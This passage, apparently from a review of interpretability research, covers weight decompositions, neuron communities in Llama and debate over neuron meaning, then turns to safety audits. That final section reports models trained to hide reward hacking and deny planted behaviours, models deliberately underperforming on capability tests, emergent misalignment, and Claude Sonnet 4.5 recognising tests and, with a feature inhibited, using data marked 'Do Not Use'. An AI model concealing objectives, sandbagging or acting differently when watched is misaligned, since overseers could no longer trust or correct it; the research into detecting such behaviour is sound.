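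Outside work raises the same concern. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes parameter decompositions as "nonunique" unless something further constrains them. Its method decomposes activations and weights together and ties each weight component to the features it reads or writes. The paper offers an alternative to Goodfire's method and does not replicate Goodfire's results. Tying weight components to features may make the components easier to interpret, but any arbitrariness in the features could carry over to the weight components.

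### Obstacles to larger models

Cao and colleagues applied their method to Qwen-3-8B, which has over a hundred times as many parameters as Goodfire's model. They could do so partly because their training signal comes from the weight matrix under study. Goodfire's adversarial method has to run the whole model repeatedly, because the adversary needs several attempts at each training step, and deeper models may need more. The published dimensions of the network that predicts importance imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as in the model it helps to explain. Several training settings also need careful adjustment for each new model.

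Bushnaq and colleagues suggest saving computation by decomposing a model only for a chosen subset of data. This could work well for a narrow investigation, but researchers would again have to decide which behaviour to study before looking for the components that produce it.

### Human choices and the six tests

Researchers chose the training text, the penalties and the level of importance that counts as active. They also chose how to combine subcomponents into larger components. Their algorithm minimises a description length,

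$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha r_i\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is how often the model needs group $i$, and $r_i$ is the group's total rank. The first term is the cost of naming a group and the second the cost of describing it. With 1,024 groups, naming one takes 10 bits, so merging two subcomponents that always occur together saves about 10 bits per use. Merging two that never occur together adds $\alpha$ per use. The researchers set $\alpha$ without much tuning and rarely used the resulting groups. The algorithm also considers only subcomponents that are important at the same position, so it could miss the link between a query and a key at different positions.

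The subcomponents recur across texts and some do well on intervention, but they are weakest on rediscovery. When the team changed one subcomponent's output, the model completed emoticons as surprised faces, as intended. However, the team had picked this case because it looked easy, and fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. On prediction, the subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features once the team ignored low importance scores. The test was whether a language model could pick out a text that didn't activate a given subcomponent.

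At each position, the 205 important subcomponents contain less than 3 per cent as many numbers as the original matrices. All 10,000 subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many belong to the MLPs, so the full set may be no smaller than the 28 million weights it describes. The method applies to every token and includes attention, which transcoders leave out. But the team have traced only a handful of behaviours, and their graphs show how strongly subcomponents influence one another but not the functions that connect them.

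## Groups of neurons found across ten million prompts

Dictionary entries and weight subcomponents can change when researchers repeat the training that produces them, whereas neurons are fixed by the model's architecture. Researchers had mostly stopped using neurons as units because many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a study of a small language model whose neurons each responded to 3.6 recognisable patterns on average. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a blind test in which a person rated dictionary features as much more interpretable than neurons.

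In 2026 several teams returned to studying neurons. An MLP computes its neurons' activations, then mixes them through a matrix to produce its output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons of neurons with sparse autoencoders had used this output. When they used the activations instead, circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller. A better gradient-based estimate of each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with dictionary features, and about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness.

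Arora and colleagues still started from a task. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) first looked for neurons that the same model repeatedly relies on together, then asked what those neurons do.

### Scoring neurons and linking them

The team used ten million prompts, half from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from web pages about mathematics. For each prompt $x$, they took the model's most likely next token $\hat y$ and scored every neuron at the last position by

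$$a(x) = \left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y \mid x)}{\partial h}\right|,$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation. The score estimates how much the log-probability of $\hat y$ would change if the activation were zero. For an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, it is 0.6. Neurons that oppose the prediction also score highly, because the formula ignores the sign.

Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They left out the last two layers, where importance was spread over more neurons. As a check, they scored neurons on addition and calendar questions. The top 40 neurons in layer 18 included 61 to 93 per cent of the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found there, depending on the type of question.

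They then built a network in which two neurons are linked if they often appear together in these lists. Raw counts would mislead, because two neurons that each appear on many prompts will often coincide by chance. Suppose neurons A and B each appear on a million of the ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would still appear together on about 100,000. Neurons C and D, which each appear on 1,000 prompts, would be expected to coincide on 0.1. The team therefore used a z-score, which in its basic form is

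$$z = \frac{n_{AB} - n_A n_B/N}{\sigma}.$$

Here $n_{AB}$ is the number of prompts on which both neurons appear, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are their separate counts, $N$ is the total number of prompts, and $\sigma$ is the typical size of chance variation. If A and B appear together on 100,300 prompts, $z$ is about 1, which is unremarkable. If C and D appear together on 50 prompts, $z$ is about 158. The team kept links between neurons that had a z-score of at least 8 and shared at least five prompts.

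### Dividing the network at six resolutions

To find groups, Shilov and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for dividing a network into densely linked "communities". It searches for the division with the highest value of

$$\sum_{\text{groups}} \left[\,W - \gamma\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\right],$$

where $W$ is the total strength of the links inside a group, $n$ is its number of neurons and $\gamma$ is the resolution. Each pair of neurons in a group therefore costs $\gamma$.

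Suppose three neurons have links of strength 300, 200 and 100. With $\gamma = 128$, keeping all three together scores 600 − 384 = 216, while keeping only the strongest pair scores 300 − 128 = 172. With $\gamma = 256$, the three score −168 and the pair scores 44, so the algorithm drops the third neuron. No single resolution suits every mechanism, so the team ran the algorithm at six resolutions, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the results.

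The researchers kept groups of up to 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the highest-scoring on more than a fifth of prompts.

### Three tests on new prompts

Neurons that appear together can have no joint effect, so the team tested the groups by ablating them on another ten million prompts. They used the KL divergence, $D$, to measure how much each ablation changed the model's next-token probabilities. If an ablation lowers a token's probability from 100 to 50 per cent, $D$ is about 0.7, and if it lowers it from 100 to 82 per cent, $D$ is about 0.2.

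The tests apply to a group $C$ within a set of layers $S$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Necessity:}\quad & D(p \parallel p_{\text{without } C}) \ge 0.7\\
\text{Sufficiency:}\quad & D(p \parallel p_{\text{only } C}) \le 0.2\\
\text{Layer necessity:}\quad & D(p \parallel p_{\text{without } S}) \ge 0.7
\end{aligned}$$

To test necessity, the team set the group's neurons in those layers to zero. To test sufficiency, they zeroed every other MLP neuron in those layers except the always-on ones. To test layer necessity, they kept only the always-on neurons in those layers. They included this last test because any group would look sufficient in layers that don't matter to the prediction. All the ablations applied only to the last position and left the attention heads and the MLPs in other layers running.

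### Six neurons for the word after "an"

After "Diagnostic services play an", Llama gives "essential" a probability of 0.75. When Shilov and colleagues removed one group of neurons, the most likely word became "crucial", which has a similar meaning but can't follow "an". The group passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7 per cent of these ended with the article "an".

Those prompts show that the group is specific to "an", but not that the model generally needs it there. The team therefore took 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", including any on which the group had not passed, and studied the group's six neurons in layers 2 to 14. The six layers that contain them have 86,016 neurons in total.

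| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all but the always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. Removing the chosen six did more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers, perhaps because some of the remaining neurons raise the probability of words that the six normally suppress. Removing the group hardly changed the predictions for a few prompts, such as "to give you an", where the rest of the phrase may be enough to predict "example".

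The team then tried each of the 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests. Each time, they kept only the neurons in that subset and removed the rest of those layers. Each neuron is in a different layer, so the table names them by layer.

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
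| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron has by far the strongest effect alone, but the group works almost as well without it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting" because the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. Anyone who ablated these neurons one at a time in this setting would conclude that none of them mattered.

Other groups are less redundant. In one that helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

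### What an explained prompt is

The groups explain 10.3 per cent of the new prompts, where a prompt counts as explained if one group passes all three tests in at least one layer. The group may account for that layer's contribution while the rest of the computation, including all the attention heads, remains unexplained. The table shows coverage under stricter requirements.

| Largest group allowed | Layers one group must explain | Prompts covered (%) |
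|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3 |
| 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7 |
| 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3 |
| 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7 |
| 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5 |

Some groups would pass the tests by luck. To estimate how many, the team took groups that had explained at least one prompt and shuffled their neurons between groups within each layer. In an experiment with one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered 2.9 per cent and the real ones 9.9 per cent, which is good evidence that the search finds real groupings. The shuffled groups probably covered as much as they did because some neurons matter greatly by themselves, like the one in the copying group. Passing the tests on a few prompts is therefore weak evidence that a group's neurons belong together.

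A prompt for which the search finds no explanation may still depend on a small group of neurons. The search misses mechanisms that work across several positions, such as reading the numbers in "2+5=" at one position and adding them at another. It also puts each neuron in only one group at each resolution, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms.

### Common phrases and familiar tasks

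Shilov and colleagues found 5,281 groups at resolution 256 that explained at least ten new prompts. They had GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, sort these groups into types of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Share of explained prompts (%) | Share of groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3 | 42.3 |
| Token suppression | 19.6 | 19.5 |
| Formatting | 19.4 | 9.3 |
| Grammar | 15.3 | 2.9 |
| Sub-word completion | 6.0 | 8.0 |
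| Topic | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Other | 2.5 | 5.3 |

Researchers have usually chosen tasks such as arithmetic, recalling facts and matching verbs to subjects. These fall under "grammar" or "retrieval and computation", two categories that together make up less than 7 per cent of the groups and about 18 per cent of the explained prompts. Most of the other groups do things that few people would call a task. One promotes "each" only when it begins "each other". Another consists of two neurons in layer 29 that make "fraction" less likely. In one sentence, removing them raised the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74.

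Even when a group resembles a familiar task, its boundaries often differ. Separate groups handle parts of number agreement, which a linguist might treat as one subject. One registers the plural "-s" on a noun, and another chooses between "is" and "are" after "there". By contrast, a single group of 42 neurons helps with multiplication, division, prime factors and converting kilometres to miles. A separate group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 handles additions, and layer 18 also contains the 28 addition neurons.

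The table may still understate how much of the model's computation fits human-defined tasks. Identifying an indirect object, for example, depends largely on attention heads, which this search leaves out. The categories are also broader than their names suggest. "Common phrases" includes choosing between near-synonyms, and "token suppression" includes promoting a token regardless of context.

People also influenced both the labels and the data used to find the groups. The team wrote the taxonomy and told the model roughly how often two of the labels had occurred in a manual review of 1,378 groups. They also added about 470,000 curated prompts to the discovery data to target behaviours already known to depend on few neurons. These prompts covered grammar in four other languages, switches between languages, computer code, quiz questions and memorised texts. They made up less than 5 per cent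 of the data, but they could have affected which groups appeared, because a rare behaviour needs only a few shared prompts to produce a link.

### Whether a neuron has one meaning

Cammarata made the strongest claim for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from Goodfire, where most of Shilov's team also work. He calls each side of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, a "pole". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs.

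Cammarata thinks that seemingly arbitrary mixtures are usually "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related uses during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". If he is right, superposition is a poor explanation for most polysemantic neurons.

Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI judged only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, a survey of reactions to the essay, thezvi warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7 per cent figure. Since the model hasn't changed, the difference must come from better tools, a looser standard or both.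 Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Cammarata concedes that the figure depends on what counts as one thing and whether weak activations are included.

The answer can also depend on whether researchers look at what activates a neuron or at what it does to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to two unrelated subjects, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but promotes "John" for both. They estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

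### Strong activations and weak ones

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper to the essay, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those small MLPs to zero raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could also tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

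A 2.9 per cent rise is more significant than it sounds. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a much smaller model's weights, a rise of about 5 per cent was equivalent to losing nearly three-quarters of the model's training. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models may therefore use a smaller share of their neurons on each token and still be harder to explain in full.

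Work on transcoders gives some independent support for treating neurons as units of computation. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons that read from and write to almost the same directions. In later layers, these copies accounted for over half of all feature activations in several models. They were also more stable across seeds than other features. In a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B with about 32,000 features, about 94 per cent of the copies had a close match in a run with another seed, compared with about 9 per cent of the other features.

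In the same study, the neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but across the full range of activations the neurons were clearly more mixed. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the team selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The feature was active on the right phrase 75.6 per cent of the time, and the neuron almost never was. Groups such as the one for "each other" suggest that a model can handle a phrase with several neurons even if none of them is dedicated to it.

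### Choices behind the groups and their record on the six tests

Shilov and colleagues chose the text, the five neurons per layer, the resolutions, the size limit and the thresholds for the tests. They also chose to measure each neuron by its effect on the model's top prediction. In the comparison on one million prompts, ranking neurons by activation alone lowered coverage from 9.9 to 2.7 per cent, slightly below that of the shuffled groups.

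The groups do very well on recurrence and intervention, since each had to affect new prompts both when removed and when kept. The strong result is partly due to selection, because the team counted only the prompts on which a group passed. The random sample for "an" avoids this problem, but they report such a check only for that group. They had a language model describe the groups but didn't test whether the descriptions predict behaviour on new text.

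On rediscovery, the six resolutions chosen for the new prompts were also the best for the original ones, and coverage was almost the same on both. The team searched only one model and caution that the groups depend on the discovery data. On compression, naming one of Llama's 458,752 MLP neurons takes 19 bits, so listing even a group of 128 takes only about 2,400. The list doesn't describe what the neurons compute, however. The coverage figure is more informative than those in the earlier cases because it comes from ablations on millions of varied prompts, though a quarter of the text was about mathematics.

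## Finding unanticipated behaviour in safety audits

A top-down study can examine only a behaviour that someone has thought to name. This is a serious limit in a safety audit, which looks for hidden or unintended behaviour. Suppose a model criticises people's work honestly unless they work for one particular company, in which case it always praises them. An auditor who tests for flattery with questions that don't mention the company would find nothing wrong. A bottom-up search of the model might reveal its unusual treatment of that company before anyone thought to test for it.

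### The hope of listing every feature

The most ambitious plan of this kind is enumerative safety, in which researchers would list all of a model's features and check the list for dangerous ones. Sam Marks, who worked on the feature circuits for Pythia's clusters, thinks many people were excited about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they saw SAEs as a step towards it.

The plan requires a nearly complete list of features. An incomplete list can still reveal a dangerous feature, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists if most features are missing. Dictionaries explained most of the variation in a layer's activations in GPT-2, but a dictionary can do this and still miss most features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test on artificial data with known features, in which three of four leading types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variation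 but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. This could happen if dictionary entries each mix several features, like an entry for "blue square". The result probably depends on how researchers build the data, since Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders recovered most of the features in their own artificial data.

Even a complete list of features would be hard to use. One dictionary for GPT-4o has 2.1 million entries, and a person who spent a minute on each would need about 17 years of full-time work. Language models can describe the entries instead, though not always accurately. A description also doesn't reveal what the model does with a feature. For example, any model trained on crime novels probably represents deception, because it needs to follow the plot.

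Marks never relied on a complete list. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, it should already be useful when it is vague and approximate. On this view, an SAE only has to give auditors a lead they can check in other ways.

### A game with a hidden objective

Researchers can test whether a tool provides such leads by playing an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and other teams try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers intended. It had also been trained to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it.

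The game shows that people can discover an objective that nobody has described to them, but not that they need SAEs to do it. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which looks for text by meaning rather than exact wording, was a good baseline in the game. He concluded that, without looking inside the model, people can learn more from its training data than he had realised. This approach only helps auditors who have the training data.

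Questioning a model isn't always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers couldn't reliably identify these models.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat, because players who have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour.

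Haiku could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

The three best tools raised this to between 52 and 58 per cent, and none of them used the model's internals. One gave the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. Another had the model write the user's next message, and the third supplied the first few words of the model's answer. A second language model wrote many different prompts for each tool, and Haiku read the results.

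The SAE tool showed Haiku which features were most active on 50 general prompts. The tool helped little on any of the main types of model, though it helped in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The table gives the number of successful investigations out of 16.

| Tool added to chat | Successes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
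| Activation oracle (a model that describes activations in words) | 14 |
| First words of the answer supplied | 15 |
| Plain text to continue | 15 |

The SAE tool found features for AI governance and for criticism of government, which led Haiku to ask about AI policy. This is how a bottom-up lead should work. However, the audited model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used to develop their tools, so the result may be better than it would be on a new model.

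In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but Haiku did not follow them up and asked general questions about puzzles and code instead. A more skilled investigator might make better use of the same features.

One of the 14 behaviours was praising only researchers at Anthropic. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped Haiku find it. However, when the model had to write the user's next message, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, Haiku found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

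These results don't rule out better uses of SAEs. The team used a dictionary made for the original Llama, and this dictionary may not represent everything that changed when they planted the behaviours. The tool also listed the features that were active rather than those that had changed. However, planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because brief training on a narrow dataset tends to alter a small and recognisable part of a model.

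### Comparing features before and after training

Earlier researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small dataset) to write code with security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on bad advice has the same effect. When a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues looked for the features that fine-tuning had changed.

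They measured how active each entry in a dictionary was before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment. If $\bar a_i$ is the average activation of entry $i$, the change is

$$\Delta_i = \bar a_i^{\text{after}} - \bar a_i^{\text{before}}.$$

The dictionary had 2.1 million entries, and the team kept the 1,000 with the largest increases. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each entry by adding its direction to the model's activations. They selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping the answers coherent. Subtracting the same directions from the fine-tuned models' activations made those models less misaligned.

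Wang and colleagues call the strongest of the ten features the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play prompts meant to bypass a chatbot's safety training. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. The team suggest that GPT-4o learned to represent such characters from ordinary text, and that training on bad advice strengthens these representations because they make bad advice more likely. The characters are also associated with many other kinds of bad behaviour, so the model becomes malicious in general.

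People would describe the training task as writing insecure code or giving bad advice, and the result as general malice. The feature represents a type of character who might do both, so it matches neither description. Researchers studying insecure code top-down would have had little reason to look for it.

### How much the researchers already knew

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was relatively easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that produced it and could use a language model to recognise it. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona and three sarcastic features were still among the 100 with the largest increases. An auditor could easily read 100 descriptions, so this is good evidence that the comparison can reveal the relevant features without a test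 for the misbehaviour. But the second step, which checks whether a feature causes the misbehaviour, still required such a test.

The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. When the team mixed good and bad training examples, the models showed no misalignment on the tests until at least 25 per cent of the health advice, or 75 per cent of the code, was bad. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

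In these experiments, the researchers already knew which feature to watch. An auditor monitoring 2.1 million features would see many rise for harmless reasons and have to decide which increases to investigate.

A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), shows how human categories can enter at this point. The researchers compared models in a way that cancels out changes due only to the subject of the training data. For each subject, they took the 200 features that had increased most and the 200 that had decreased most. They read the features' descriptions and prioritised features for harmful content, manipulation and mockery, among other categories, and suppressed features for refusal, safety guidance and empathy. This is a sensible way to study a known problem, but it could discard a feature for a kind of misbehaviour not on their list.

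### Comparisons in system cards

Developers have also compared features across training before releasing a model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes one such audit. The researchers used honeypot prompts, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" was among those that became much more active on these prompts over the course of training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that other features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, also became active more often.

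When the team inhibited these features, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports. In one scenario, the model normally refused to train a system on user data marked "Do Not Use". With the "fake or suspicious content" feature inhibited, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. Even with such features inhibited, it misbehaved no more often overall than two earlier Claude models.

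Inhibiting a feature shows what effect it can have, but not how much it matters in normal use. The team sampled ten answers to each of 100 honeypot prompts and checked whether the features' natural activity predicted which answers would be misaligned. Among answers that didn't mention a test, this activity predicted misalignment only weakly. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of the variation in behaviour. The company also notes that the model's behaviour need not be deceptive, because recognising a test might remind it of its ethical principles.

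Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so researchers could have noticed its awareness of being tested without looking inside the model. The features added evidence that this awareness also affects behaviour when the model doesn't mention it.

In 2026, Anthropic continued to look inside its models for awareness of tests, and reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. *Section 4b*, part of an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a system that sampled transcripts during training and used SAE features to monitor them for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. The SAE dictionary was learned without supervision, but the researchers used it to watch for concepts they had already named.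 *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the same summary, warns that the dictionaries may be too small to include every relevant feature and that a feature's effects can change during training.

### When the property is already known

An auditor who already knows which property to look for may do better with a linear probe trained on labelled examples. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well probes and SAEs detect harmful intent in prompts to the chatbot version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including some disguised in ways that didn't appear in the training data.

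The team expected ordinary probes to do better on familiar kinds of prompt. But they thought a classifier restricted to a few SAE features might do better on unfamiliar ones, because it would have fewer opportunities to learn accidental patterns. Ordinary probes turned out to be nearly perfect on both kinds. Classifiers that used at least five SAE features did almost as well on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones. After this and other disappointing results, the team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

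Marks questioned how much the experiment shows about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not help a classifier handle unfamiliar data, because the best classifier might not depend on only a few concepts.

Another reader pointed out that the model's own category might differ slightly from the human one. If Gemma had a feature that agreed with people's judgements of harmful intent in 98 per cent of cases, a probe trained on human labels would beat a classifier based on that feature, but the feature might better predict what Gemma does. The reader suggested testing whether SAE features predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. Smith and colleagues also accept that Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept. Whatever the reason the probe performs better, it is the better tool for an auditor who needs to detect harmful prompts.

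### SAEs for unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) draw on such results in *Position* to recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts. They note that other tools often do better when the concept is already known. They call a concept unknown if researchers couldn't have named it as the answer to their question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, everyone understands surprise, but a researcher may not know in advance that surprising headlines get more clicks.

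SAEs have done poorly in large comparisons where researchers supplied the concepts. In one, SAEs had to detect or promote 500 concepts, and simpler methods did better at both. Peng and colleagues give two reasons. An SAE's imperfect reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, which makes detection harder. Developers also already train chatbots to follow instructions, so asking for a concept is an effective way to promote it.

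SAEs have done better on questions whose answer was a concept. To find out what makes people click on headlines, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model directly. A similar analysis of people's ratings of chatbot answers showed that raters often preferred toxic answers, which developers would want to know before training on those ratings.

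Unreliable features do less harm in this kind of work because researchers can test the ideas without the SAE. If a feature suggests that surprise matters, they can label the headlines for surprise and check whether it does. Similarly, an auditor can question a model about a topic that a feature suggests.

The division is less clean than Peng and colleagues suggest. The DeepMind team used an SAE to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended with a bracket. Looking for misleading patterns of this kind is a discovery task, but in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods. They write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers compared them with a strong alternative. The SAE tool also seldom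 helped in AuditBench, another discovery task. Discovery is probably still the best use of SAEs, but auditors need to check whether a simpler method would find the same thing.

Marks disagrees that most of interpretability's expected value lies in discovery, and guesses that finding unexpected problems accounts for about 35 per cent of it. He puts more weight on cases where people know what is wrong but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, in his circuit for the classifier that confused profession with gender, researchers could remove the gender features without labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. He grants that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

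### Rare mechanisms and frequent ones

In his January 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis, Eric Michaud argues that as models grow, unsupervised tools would miss very rare mechanisms but might catch new ones that a model uses often.

Rare mechanisms are hard to find because, under the original theory, a model seldom uses them. With the exponent of 0.4 from the earlier example, a model would use the 10,000th quantum about eight times in ten million predictions, and the 100,000th about once in 30 million. Shilov and colleagues searched ten million prompts and linked neurons only if they shared at least five prompts. The 10,000th quantum might just meet that threshold, but the 100,000th would probably not appear in the prompts at all. SAEs also tend to leave out rare features.

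If a larger model only adds less frequently used skills, as in the original theory, most of what is new in it would be hard to find. But Minniti and colleagues propose that a model learns some useful skills late because they build on others, in which case a new mechanism could also be common. A new mechanism that a larger model uses on a noticeable share of its inputs should show up in a dictionary or in a comparison with an earlier model.

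How often a mechanism is active depends on the text researchers search. Features for suspicious content may seldom be active on ordinary web pages, but they were active on Anthropic's honeypot prompts. Auditors can make a rare mechanism easier to find by choosing prompts likely to activate it, but they may not know which prompts to try if the behaviour depends on an unusual trigger.

### Auditors' choices and the six tests

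Auditors choose the prompts, the model versions to compare and the number of features to read, and they decide which descriptions sound worrying. In AuditBench, a language model also discarded positions in the text where the active features had no common theme. This made the output easier to read but could hide a unit that doesn't match any human theme.

The evidence for the toxic persona feature is strong on recurrence and intervention. The feature was active in every emergently misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, and steering with it changed behaviour in both directions. On prediction, in their main experiments the increase in its activity perfectly separated misaligned models from the others, whereas the features in Sonnet 4.5 predicted individual answers only weakly. The evidence on rediscovery is limited. Different training datasets strengthened the same feature, but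 the team looked for it in only one dictionary, and another might not contain it.

Ten features are a short summary of a broad change in behaviour, but the team didn't measure compression. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. Coverage is the hardest test for an audit. Researchers can count how many planted behaviours an auditor finds, but nobody knows how many unexpected behaviours a real model has.
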